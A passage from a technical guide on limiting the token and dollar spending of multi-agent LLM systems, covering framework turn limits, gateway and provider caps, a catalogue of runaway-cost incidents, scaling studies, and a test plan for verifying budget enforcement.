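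A single request can also involve several models. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists a beta feature, first released with GPT-5.6 in July, that lets a model delegate work to subagents within one API request. An operator who uses it has to find out whether the output limit also covers the subagents.

A turn limit stops an agent after a set number of steps. It is a common safeguard against loops but a poor guide to cost, because many agents resend the whole conversation at every step. If each step adds 5,000 tokens, doubling the limit from 20 steps to 40 almost quadruples the total input, from about 1.05 million tokens to 4.1 million.

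Khan tested turn limits as cost caps because some developers use them that way. He ran an agent that kept retrying a failed step and compared its spending with a cap of 0.54 cents. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen are frameworks for building agents, and LiteLLM is a gateway that can give each key a budget. The table shows the agent's average spending as a percentage of the cap.

| Control | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
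|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, 20 steps | 118% | 881% | 606% |
| CrewAI, 5 iterations | 80% | 1,395% | no completed runs |
| AutoGen, 4 turns | 32% | 908% | 172% |
| LangGraph with a cost check after each call | 116% | 168% | 113% |
| LiteLLM key budget | 105% | 168% | 113% |
| Khan's library, with reservations | 12% | 0% | 34% |

Four turns of AutoGen cost a third of the cap with one model and nine times the cap with another. The two controls that track cost did better, but both exceeded the cap because they check only after each call. Khan's library never exceeded the cap, but with Claude it refused every call, so the agent did no work.

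The percentages are so high partly because the cap was tiny. In a second test, with Claude Sonnet 4 and a cap of two cents, the five conventional controls still exceeded the cap in all 30 repetitions, while Khan's library never did. As in Khan's test of the race between workers, the repetitions were nearly identical.

CrewAI completed no runs with Llama because the model sometimes produced badly formatted tool calls. CrewAI's internal retries ran out before its iteration limit could take effect. A turn limit can therefore miss failed attempts, even if the provider charges for them.

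### What agent frameworks offer

Ye and Tan used documentation from 2025 to compare eight frameworks: LangGraph, AutoGen, CrewAI, the OpenAI Agents SDK, Google ADK, Amazon Bedrock, LlamaIndex and smolagents. They found the following about limits:

| Feature | Built in | Partly supported |
|---|---|---|
| Iteration limit | All eight | – |
| Timeout | All eight | – |
| Token limit | All except LangGraph | LangGraph |

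Ye and Tan conclude that none of the eight frameworks offers cost budgets, deadlines or a rule that keeps workers' budgets within their parent's. But their comparison has one row for "Agent Contract", which they invented and the other frameworks therefore lack, and no separate rows for these features. A timeout also does much of what a deadline does.

The comparison leaves out whether a token limit applies to one response or a whole run, and whether it includes workers, both of which an operator needs to know. Parts of it may also be out of date, since Microsoft was already merging AutoGen into another framework.

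Khan's work confirms the iteration limits in LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and the OpenAI Agents SDK. It also shows that limits don't always work well. In Mastra, another framework, a component meant to limit tokens didn't run on each pass through the agent's loop. An example in the documentation for Pydantic AI failed because of its own default token limit. A maintainer of the OpenAI Agents SDK acknowledged that the SDK had no good way to wind down a run that reached its turn limit.

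### Budgets for keys, developers and accounts

A gateway can keep a budget for each key, as LiteLLM does, or for each person. According to Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits*, a company can cap each developer's spending by day, week or month. Once a developer passes the cap, the gateway refuses their requests until the period ends or an administrator raises the cap. One request can therefore take spending over the cap, and so can several if workers make them at the same time. These budgets include a worker's calls only if the worker uses the same key or login.

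Providers can also limit spending. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes two controls. A spend alert sends a notification but lets calls continue, while a hard limit makes OpenAI reject them. A hard limit covers a calendar month and can apply to one project or a whole organization. It counts every call billed to that project or organization, so a system can't get around it by starting more workers.

However, a monthly limit applies to all of a project's root requests together, not to each one separately. Suppose the contract comparison runs under a project limit of $2,000, and its merging step keeps rejecting the workers' results. Rerunning all eight workers costs about $15 and takes 12 minutes. The run could do this about 130 times, over roughly 26 hours, before reaching the limit. OpenAI would then reject every call in the project, including those from other root requests, until someone raised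 the limit or the month ended.

Enforcement also lags behind spending. OpenAI warns that its systems can process a small amount of extra usage before the limit takes effect, but gives no figure. A commenter in *Track usage and spend by API key*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, put the excess at 10–20%, but this appears to be unconfirmed. The excess probably depends on how fast the system spends. The contract comparison spends about 75 cents a minute on average, so a ten-minute delay would cost about $7.50 for one run. If a fault started 1,000 runs at once, the same delay would cost about $7,500.

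A provider can change what a spending cap does. When OpenAI introduced project caps in 2024, it said on its settings page that it would reject calls above the cap. Willison, in *Managing your work in the API platform with Projects*, welcomed this because he could publish a demo without risking bankruptcy if it became popular. Later, the caps stopped blocking calls. In *Project limits not being respected*, a customer describes setting a $1 limit on a test project, exceeding it and receiving only a warning email. The customer reports that OpenAI's support staff confirmed the change and admitted the documentation was wrong.

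OpenAI added the current hard limits on July 22, 2026. A customer who set a cap in 2024 and never tested it could have had no hard cap for part of the time in between.

Anthropic's *Rate limits* explains that a customer can set a monthly limit below the maximum for its account, and that calls fail once spending reaches it. Anthropic also has an API for daily, weekly or monthly limits on a user, a workspace or an organization. Mistral AI's *Manage Workspace usage and limits* describes a monthly cap for each workspace, which is off by default. When a workspace reaches its cap, Mistral rejects further calls until the next billing period begins or the customer raises the cap, according to its *Usage limits*.

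Software has to recognize these refusals. OpenAI returns error 429 both when a customer reaches a spending limit and when they send requests too quickly. A program that waits and retries after every 429 could keep retrying until the end of the month, so it should read the more specific code that comes with the error. Anthropic returns error 400 when an account reaches its spending limit.

| Cap | What it counts | At the limit | Delay | Are workers included? |
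|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output limit | Output of one response | The response ends | None | Each call has its own limit |
| Turn limit | Steps in an agent's loop | The loop ends | None | Only if they share the counter |
| Run budget, checked after calls | Reported tokens or cost | New calls stop | Until running calls return | Only if they share the budget |
| Key or developer budget | Cost of calls through a gateway | New calls stop | Until running calls return | Only under the same key or login |
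| Provider's hard limit | Spending in a project or account | The provider rejects calls | Not immediate at OpenAI | Yes, if billed there |
| Spend alert | Spending in a project or account | Someone gets a message | Depends on billing data | Yes, if billed there |

### Telling a model its budget

A developer can also put the budget in the prompt and update it during the run. This is only a soft limit, since nothing stops the model from exceeding it. In a composite system the number also goes out of date quickly, because other workers are drawing on the budget at the same time.

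Stated budgets can still greatly reduce token use. Ye and Tan cite *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (Han et al., 2024), which reported that such prompts cut token use by 68% while accuracy fell by less than 5%. But the paper also found that models often exceed a tight budget, which it calls "token elasticity", so the instruction is least reliable when little budget remains.

Ye and Tan's own experiments support both findings. In one, an agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and a second agent reviewed it. Under a contract, the agents had at most 50,000 tokens and three rounds, and they could see how much of their budget remained. Without one, they had no token limit and up to six rounds. The contract reduced average use by 90%, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The success rate fell from 60% to 53%, a difference of five problems, which could be due to chance.

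This saving must have come from the prompts and the lower limit on rounds, not the hard token limit, because even one run of 50,000 tokens would have made the variance about three times what Ye and Tan report. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the prompts from that of the round limit. Average tokens per call fell from about 3,800 to 770, so the agents may well have written less, though shorter conversations would also have given them less to read. Without a contract, a few very long runs probably raised the average, since the standard deviation was about twice the mean.

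In the research experiment from the previous section, the agent that used 56,000 tokens had a prompt that set a limit of 40,000. This was only one agent in 50 trials, but limits are mainly meant for unusual runs like that one.

Hard limits can themselves cause failures. Ye and Tan gave a model 50 logic puzzles under three combinations of reasoning effort and time limit. The model solved 70% at the fastest setting, which had no extended reasoning and a 30-second limit, and 86% at the slowest, which had medium reasoning effort and a 90-second limit. But 26% of the fast runs timed out, compared with 10% of the slow ones. If those runs count as failures, the model solved about 95% of the puzzles it finished at both settings, so timeouts account for most of the difference in success.

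### Khan's catalogue of overruns

Khan's catalogue is the most detailed public evidence here of how agent spending gets out of control. He chose projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each had at least 1,000 stars, a rough sign of popularity, and either offered a budget or token limit or had a fault report that mentioned runaway costs in its title. He then searched the projects' public fault reports for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway".

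Most cases came from a search in the summer of 2025 that returned about 950 results. A language model filtered the results before Khan read them. He found most of the other cases by hand that autumn. He kept 110 cases from 21 projects, dating from 2023 to April 2026. He describes 63 as confirmed incidents, 28 as gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 as requests for a missing feature, and 5 as mixed. He sorted all 110 into eight groups by what drove up the cost.

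| Group | Cases | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Missing or unreliable cost figures | 22 | 9 |
| Growing context, such as long conversations | 13 | 7 |
| Storage that multiplies costs | 13 | 5 |
| Missing or broken budget controls | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation to many workers | 11 | 6 |
| Settings that software silently drops | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media that multiply costs | 6 | 2 |

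One user reported about $2,150 in unintended spending, which is most of the money in the catalogue. In another case, a user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, spent $235 in four days because of a loop in the feature that shortens long conversations. Developers fixed that fault within two days of the report. A later report of the same problem referred to at least ten similar reports from August to December 2025.

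The largest single call came from a Mastra component that used a model to keep track of an agent's work and sent up to 2 million tokens at once. At an illustrative price of $4 per million uncached input tokens, that call would cost $8. A check after the call would be too late to prevent it, and a turn limit would count it as one step or miss it.

The eight groups are only a rough guide. The moderate agreement between Khan and his second rater corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of 0.44, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The two raters agreed well only on missing cost figures and on images and other media. Many cases fit more than one group. For example, software may ignore a setting that limits retries, which makes the same report both a dropped setting and a retry loop. (One passage in Khan's paper still claims that nobody measured this agreement, presumably because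 it survives from an earlier draft.)

Agreement was much higher, at 0.837, on four simpler labels: fixed bug, unfixed bug, statement by a maintainer, and feature request. The raters agreed on 101 of 113 ratings. But this doesn't directly confirm the figure of 63 incidents, because Khan separated incidents from other cases independently of these labels. Of the 110 cases, 82 carry one of the two bug labels. It seems safer to read 63 as one person's reasonable count.

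The catalogue also cannot show how often overruns happen. Khan looked for projects with signs of cost problems, used only public reports in English, and had no figures for how many people used each project. Commercial products whose fault reports are private are missing. The number of cases rose from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, but many more people were building agents by then.

To check whether his search terms had created the pattern, Khan examined 20 popular agent projects that he chose without regard to budgets. He found possible cases in 12 of them, with similar causes, so the problem is less likely to be limited to the original 21 projects. However, only one person classified these cases, and for many of them Khan had read only the title and first comment.

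### What a cap catches and misses

Caps work best against faults that keep adding cost. An agent stuck in a retry loop, or one whose workers keep starting more workers, will eventually reach any limit that covers all its calls. The operator doesn't have to predict or understand the fault. Khan argues that a sound cap would limit the cost of problems in all eight groups, although it would directly fix only the missing or broken budget controls.

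A cost cap works only if the recorded costs are correct. If software records a call with no usage data as free, a loop of such calls never reaches the limit. A cap can also fail when software drops settings, because the limit may be one of them. The catalogue can't show how often caps succeed, because people rarely report overruns that a cap prevented.

A cap also doesn't stop harmful actions that take only a call or two, such as deleting the supplier database. The average call in the contract comparison costs about 16 cents, so a $20 cap allows more than 120 calls. A cap low enough to prevent one bad call would also prevent the comparison. Restricting which tools an agent can use, or requiring approval for deletions, addresses such actions much more directly.

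A cap in dollars also allows more work whenever prices fall. OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna in September 2026 at one fortieth of the contract comparison's illustrative price for every class of token. At Luna's prices, the same tokens would cost about 42 cents instead of $16.60. An operator who switched to Luna and kept the $20 cap would allow 40 times as many tokens. This may be fine for the company's budget, but the cap would no longer keep the task within its usual scope.

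An attacker can also use a cap to shut down a service. If they can make a public product waste tokens, they may be able to use up its monthly limit in a day, after which the provider rejects everyone's calls. Putting each product in a separate project with its own cap would at least keep the others running.

Work can also continue after the budget for a run has closed. In October, OpenAI began letting agents schedule their own follow-up tasks on its Agents API, a service that runs agents for customers. The later work would count toward a monthly project limit but not toward a budget for a single run.

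Even a provider's hard limit doesn't cover work paid for through another account. OpenAI's models have also been available through Amazon Bedrock since June 2026, and a limit on an OpenAI project doesn't apply to calls billed through Amazon. Eligible ChatGPT subscribers can claim up to $500 a month in API credits for an organization they own. At the illustrative prices, an employee could use those credits to run 30 contract comparisons a month without adding to the company's total.

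Administrators can make this harder within their own OpenAI organization. Since September, they have been able to restrict who creates new keys and require those keys to expire, but existing keys keep working when creation is restricted. These controls also don't affect accounts that belong to someone else.

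## Choosing a limit and testing whether it holds

Even if a gateway enforces a limit perfectly, the limit can be set too low, which stops work people wanted, or too high, which lets a stuck system run for hours. The best guide for setting it is usually a record of how much legitimate runs have used.

### Setting a limit from recorded runs

Suppose the company runs 2,000 comparisons a month, each covering eight contracts. For one month it records every run's total, with only a very high emergency limit. The operator sorts the totals, reads the largest few dozen runs by hand, and removes any that were stuck, since they would make the limit too high. The other long runs stay in the data, because discarding them as well would make the limit too low.

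The operator then decides how many legitimate runs the limit may stop. If conditions don't change, the next run is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of totals. Setting the limit at the *k*th largest of *n* recorded totals therefore gives:

expected share of false stops = *k* / (*n* + 1)

If the limit is set at the 20th largest total from 2,000 runs, a similar new run has about a 1% chance of exceeding it. Setting it at the second largest total lowers that chance to about 0.1%. With only 50 runs, even a limit set at the largest total leaves a 2% chance. An operator who wants to be 95% confident that the largest recorded total is above the 99th percentile needs 299 runs.

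Suppose the 20th largest total is 6 million tokens and the second largest is 9 million. At the illustrative prices, a million tokens of this work cost about $5.22. A limit of 6 million would stop about 20 legitimate runs a month, each after it had spent $31. A limit of 9 million would stop about two. If one run a month gets stuck, it would waste another $16 under the higher limit, so the higher limit is clearly better for controlling spending. A lower limit makes sense if the extra work could do harm, or if a person can approve an extension so quickly that stopping a legitimate run hardly matters.

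A single limit won't suit jobs of different sizes. If it is high enough for 80 contracts, a comparison of eight could use nine times its normal total. The operator can instead allow about 2.8 times the expected use, which is 300,000 tokens plus 360,000 per contract. Intake should count the contracts, because an orchestrator that supplied the count could raise its own limit.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes similar classes of task for a product that searches the web. Early versions sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query, so Anthropic wrote guidelines into the prompts. Simple fact-finding gets one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison gets two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research may get more than ten subagents. These are soft limits, but an operator could set hard limits using the same classes.

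Once a limit is in place, the records no longer show how long the stopped runs would have taken. The operator can find out by letting a random 5% of the runs that reach the limit continue to twice the limit, with someone watching. If most of them go on to produce a good report, the limit is too low.

### When there are few records

A new product may have too few complete runs to base a limit on, but plenty of records of individual subtasks. Wang and colleagues' planner, built for work with a budget and a deadline, uses such records. For each subtask and model, it takes as input the success rate of one attempt and the expected length of the output. It simulates the rest of the job under different choices of model and number of attempts, picks the choice most likely to finish the job within both limits, and then uses the results to plan again.

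An operator can use the same kind of estimate to choose a limit. Suppose each of the eight workers produces acceptable findings 90% of the time and otherwise starts again, using another 360,000 tokens. A limit of 4.62 million tokens allows four repeats in total. If failures are independent, about 0.4% of runs will need more than four.

That assumption can badly understate the number of false stops. Suppose that in 2% of runs the contracts are poor scans, and every worker's success rate falls to 50%. About 81% of those runs will need more than four repeats, so the overall rate of false stops rises to about 2%. Data from whole runs include the effects of such shared causes, so the operator should switch to using those data as soon as there are enough.

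### Limits across requests

A limit on each run doesn't cap the total for a job that a person or agent splits across many root requests, so the operator also needs a limit for each account and period. Each call must fit within both limits, and the gateway should reserve tokens from both in one atomic step.

The daily limit can be proportionally tighter than the limit per run, because long and short runs average out. Suppose the company makes 100 comparisons a day, with an average of 3.3 million tokens each and a standard deviation of 0.9 million. If the runs are independent, the day's total will usually be within 18 million tokens of 330 million. The per-run limit of 9 million would alone allow 900 million a day. A daily limit of 400 million would catch a process that started an extra comparison every half hour, adding about 158 million tokens a day, even if each comparison looked normal.

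The number of requests varies more than their average size, for example at the end of a quarter, so the operator should base the limit on recorded daily totals. A year has only about 250 working days, which is too few to estimate a false-stop rate much below 1 in 250. A reasonable limit is the total from the busiest legitimate day plus a margin, with a person on call to raise it.

One extra comparison every night would add only about 1% to the company's daily total, too little for any sensible daily limit to catch. It would be visible in the totals for smaller groups. For example, if a lawyer normally asks for five comparisons a week, seven more from that lawyer's schedule will stand out. The operator should therefore keep totals for each person and each schedule as well as for the whole company. Agents must not be able to create these groups themselves, or an agent could get a new allowance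 by opening a new account.

The period a limit covers also matters. If the limit resets at midnight, a process can use a full day's allowance at 11:50 p.m. and another at 12:10 a.m. A limit on use over the previous 24 hours prevents this. An additional limit over a longer period, perhaps 30 days, catches slow growth that never breaks the daily limit.

### What more tokens buy

Records show how much past runs used, but not whether longer runs would have achieved more. Researchers have studied this by giving the same models larger and larger budgets.

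In cybersecurity tests, AISI found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. AISI cautions that its samples were too small to estimate the success rates precisely. In another study, it tested seven models on two simulated networks, one of which required a 32-step attack. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

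A curve like this has no natural stopping point, but each doubling of the limit costs more than the last. Suppose an acceptable report is worth $400 and each doubling raises success by 5 percentage points, so a doubling is worth $20 per run on average. If 40% of runs are unfinished at 6 million tokens, raising the limit to 12 million costs at most $12.50 per run on average. If 35% are still unfinished at 12 million, raising it to 24 million costs up to $22. On these figures, the operator should probably stop at 12 million.

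*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured four agent systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It used Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a 400-point advantage means odds of 10 to 1. Making independent attempts and keeping the best one gains exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, because the best of ten times as many attempts has 10 to 1 odds of winning. All four systems kept improving, but their gains per tenfold increase shrank after an initial peak.

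McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared different kinds of task under one procedure. In their main experiment, six models attempted tasks from five benchmarks, with five runs per task in each of two conditions. In one condition, the model was told whether each answer was correct, and in the other, only that its answer had been saved. Models could submit up to 999 answers, and software summarized earlier work when the context grew too long. The table compares results at the top of each benchmark's usual budget range with results at the experiment's larger budget, averaged over models and both conditions.

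| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench, command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench, medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

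HealthBench is the clearest case where more tokens didn't help, because the budget rose more than 600-fold. The small gains on the two programming benchmarks are weaker evidence because their usual budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports an improvement of about 25% on the same two benchmarks when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, and the gains differed widely between models.

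These results probably overstate what an ordinary user would get. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts also helped more when the model was told whether an answer was right, adding 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. No such feedback is available for a contract comparison, so its curve may flatten earlier.

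### What more agents buy

Anthropic's research product uses an orchestrator and parallel subagents. In the company's own tests, a system with Claude Opus 4 as the orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. Anthropic attributes this mainly to the system's ability to use enough tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of long web searches, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

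The comparison doesn't appear to hold effort constant. Anthropic says that agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. It also says that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel and are a poorer fit for multi-agent systems.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of using several agents from the effect of using more computation. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents working separately, agents under an orchestrator, agents discussing among themselves, and a mixture of the last two. They tested 260 combinations of design, model and benchmark. The table shows how far the teams scored above or below the single agent, from the worst design to the best.

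| Benchmark | Single agent's score | Relative change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Software engineering | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

The average change was −0.3%. Teams did well in financial analysis because different agents could study news, company filings and operations at the same time. In Minecraft, a single agent could make an item by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting it. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and it used up its budget on messages.

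Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to reduce performance when a single agent already scored above about 45%. This is only a rough guide, since their statistical model explained 37% of the variation in results held back for testing. They also leave unclear how closely they matched the computation. They write in one passage that they matched the maximum number of iterations and in another that they matched total tokens, yet they report that teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent. If teams did use more, some of the gain in financial analysis may be due to the extra tokens, and the losses elsewhere look worse.

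*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) shows how an average can mislead someone choosing the number of agents. When teams of agents built web applications, tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, but total tokens kept rising as the teams grew, so eight agents still used more than four.

### How control changes the curve

Two systems with the same models and budget can also use that budget very differently. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of orchestrator in *Thinking Before Thinking*. One chose each action in a single call that included the full history. The other took separate steps to assess progress, propose options, weigh them against the remaining budget and assign the work. They tested both on ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks that require rebuilding a program from its documentation and behaviour, with budgets of 400 to 1,200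 model calls.

With GPT-5.5, the simpler orchestrator scored about 64% at every budget and used only 18% of the largest budget. The staged orchestrator's score rose from 64.1% to 71.5% as the budget grew. With Claude Opus 4.8, the simpler orchestrator went from 376 calls to 768 but gained less than 3 points. The staged one scored 56.6% at 400 calls, compared with 62.7% for the simpler one, but did slightly better than it at 1,200. Planning used up calls that a short run needed for the task. On chess problems in another benchmark, the staged orchestrator did worse than the simpler one, apparently because further checking sometimes led it to abandon correct answers.

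An operator who recorded only the simpler orchestrator with GPT-5.5 might reasonably have set a limit of 400 calls. If the operator then switched orchestrators, that limit would have lowered the score by about 7 points. The operator should therefore record new runs whenever the orchestrator changes, even if the model stays the same. Dahal and colleagues counted calls rather than tokens and warn that calls can differ greatly in length, so their results don't show which orchestrator was more efficient per token.

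### The code-review experiment

Limits can also greatly reduce token use with little apparent loss. In Ye and Tan's code-review experiment, contracts cut average token use by 90% (92% on medium problems and 76% on easy ones). Tokens per solved problem fell from about 57,700 to 6,500.

Success dropped from 60.0% to 52.9% (p = 0.13). If contracts had no effect on success, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 13% of the time. The contracts may still have reduced success, since a rough 95% confidence interval calculated from the p-value runs from a gain of 2 percentage points to a loss of 16. An operator who can't accept a loss of 16 points would need a larger test.

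The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the token limit, because the contracts changed the prompts and the limit on rounds too, and allowed at most six model calls. Average rounds fell from 3.0 to 1.7 and average calls from 9.0 to 4.5. To tell the causes apart, an experimenter could run the same problems separately with only the token limit, only the limit on rounds, and only the budget messages, and compare each result with a run that has no limits.

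### Why a fixed limit ages

The work that a limit allows depends on two things that keep changing, the price of a token and the number of tokens a task needs:

tasks allowed by a dollar limit = limit / (price per token × tokens per task)

If the price of a given capability falls tenfold in a year, the same dollar limit allows ten times as much work. The price can fall because tokens get cheaper, because models need fewer of them, or both. If tokens become five times cheaper and tasks need half as many, a dollar limit allows ten times as much work and a token limit allows twice as much.

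Token prices can change suddenly, as they did when OpenAI cut its prices in July 2026. But a cheaper model lowers the price of a contract comparison only if it can do the comparison well enough. If it needs three times as many tokens, or produces a report that a lawyer has to redo, much of the saving disappears. Estimates of how fast prices fall therefore depend on the task and on how good the result has to be.

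Estimates of what a fixed number of tokens can achieve also disagree:

- With 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI estimates that the length of cybersecurity task models can complete has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. This is nearly sixfold a year.
- On the 32-step network attack with 10 million tokens, AISI found that the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for a model from August 2024 to 9.8 for one from February 2026. This is about threefold a year.
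- McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models used fewer output tokens to solve tasks on four of six benchmarks, but found no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

These figures measure different things. A model that solves harder tasks with the same budget may still need as many tokens as before for easy ones. Steps in an attack also differ in difficulty, so completing six times as many isn't necessarily six times as much work. AISI also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests.

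AISI found that, for models released over the past year, task length grew about 60% faster with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. For the most capable models, the larger budget raised the estimated length from about 2 hours to 14. As models improve, a high token limit may therefore become less restrictive faster than a low one, at least for this kind of work.

An operator can measure the change directly by rerunning a fixed set of, say, 50 past comparisons with each new model and recording the tokens and dollars per acceptable report. If a new model needs 1.5 million tokens instead of 3.18 million, the limit of 9 million allows six times the normal work instead of 2.8 times. Lowering the limit to about 4.2 million would restore the old margin.

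Every limit should have an expiry date, perhaps three months away, and the operator should review it after any change of model, price or orchestrator. It is safer to let software propose changes and have a person approve any increase, because a limit that software recalculated every week from recent runs would keep rising if the system's use crept upwards.

### A test plan

A well-chosen limit is useful only if the meter counts everything and the gateway enforces the limit. The operator can test both with a separate account that nothing else uses, so that its bill covers only the tests.

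| Test | Pass criterion |
|---|---|
| Send one call of known size by each route | Each call appears once, under the right request, with the correct token count |
| Start eight calls at once with 100,000 tokens left, reserving 30,000 for each | Exactly three calls start, every time |
| Kill a worker before it sends a call | The whole reservation returns to the budget |
| Kill a worker after it sends a call | The reservation stays in place until someone can establish the cost |
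| Queue a task to start two hours after the answer | The total stays open, and the task counts against the original request |
| Have a worker call the provider with another key | The network blocks the call |
| Make a call from outside the system with a company key | The comparison with the bill reveals it within a day |
| Divide a 30-million-token job among ten requests, with an account limit of 20 million | The ten requests together use no more than 20 million |
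| Compare all the records with the bill | Every billed call matches one record or is a deliberate bypass, with no unexplained tokens |

The planted calls should cover every way the system can reach a model, including the orchestrator, a worker, a queue, a schedule, a tool and an automatic retry. Making each call twice as large as the one before helps identify which calls the meter missed. With eight calls from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, the correct total is 255,000. If the meter shows 215,000, the missing 40,000 must be the calls of 8,000 and 32,000, as long as the meter counted nothing twice.

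A small program that imitates the provider can test simultaneous starts. It holds back every response until all eight workers have asked to start, which forces the worst case and costs nothing to repeat. The operator should vary the timing and run the test about 1,000 times. If the repetitions are independent and none fails, the true failure rate is probably below 0.3%. After only 30 runs without a failure, the rate could still be almost 10%. The operator should also switch off the reservations once to confirm that the test then fails. A few runs with the real provider are still necessary, because an imitation won't reproduce faults such as missing token counts.

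The pass criterion has to fit the system's design. In the ProgramBench experiment, the software checked the budget only between rounds of work, and some totals slightly exceeded it. Such a system fails a test that allows no overshoot but could pass one that allows for the calls already running. The operator should write down the permitted overshoot before the test and set the limit low enough that the limit plus the overshoot is still acceptable.

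After killing a worker in a crash test, the tester should also restart it and let it try to use its old reservation, which the gateway should refuse. Sending the same settlement message twice should return the unused tokens only once. The tester should repeat the delayed-task test with no budget left and confirm that the task doesn't start. For a recurring job, the tester should instead check that every run counts towards the account's limit.

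The two tests with other keys check different defences. Blocking the worker's connection shows that the network rules work, but it doesn't test whether anyone would notice a call that got through. The call from outside is meant to succeed, so that the operator can see whether comparing the trace with the bill reveals it. The trace won't include this call, so coverage should fall by exactly the size of the call.

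After these tests, the operator should run a real contract comparison with a limit of about 1.6 million tokens, half of what the comparison needs. The system should stop making new calls at the limit and send the lawyer a report that lists the contracts it doesn't cover. The operator can then apply the intended limit for two weeks in a trial mode that only records which runs it would have stopped. If the limit was meant to stop 0.1% of runs and would have stopped 2%, it is too low or the work has changed.

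The whole plan is worth repeating after any update to the gateway, the agent software or the provider's interface. Between updates, sending one planted call a day through each route costs very little, and a missing call will show within a day that part of the system has stopped reporting.
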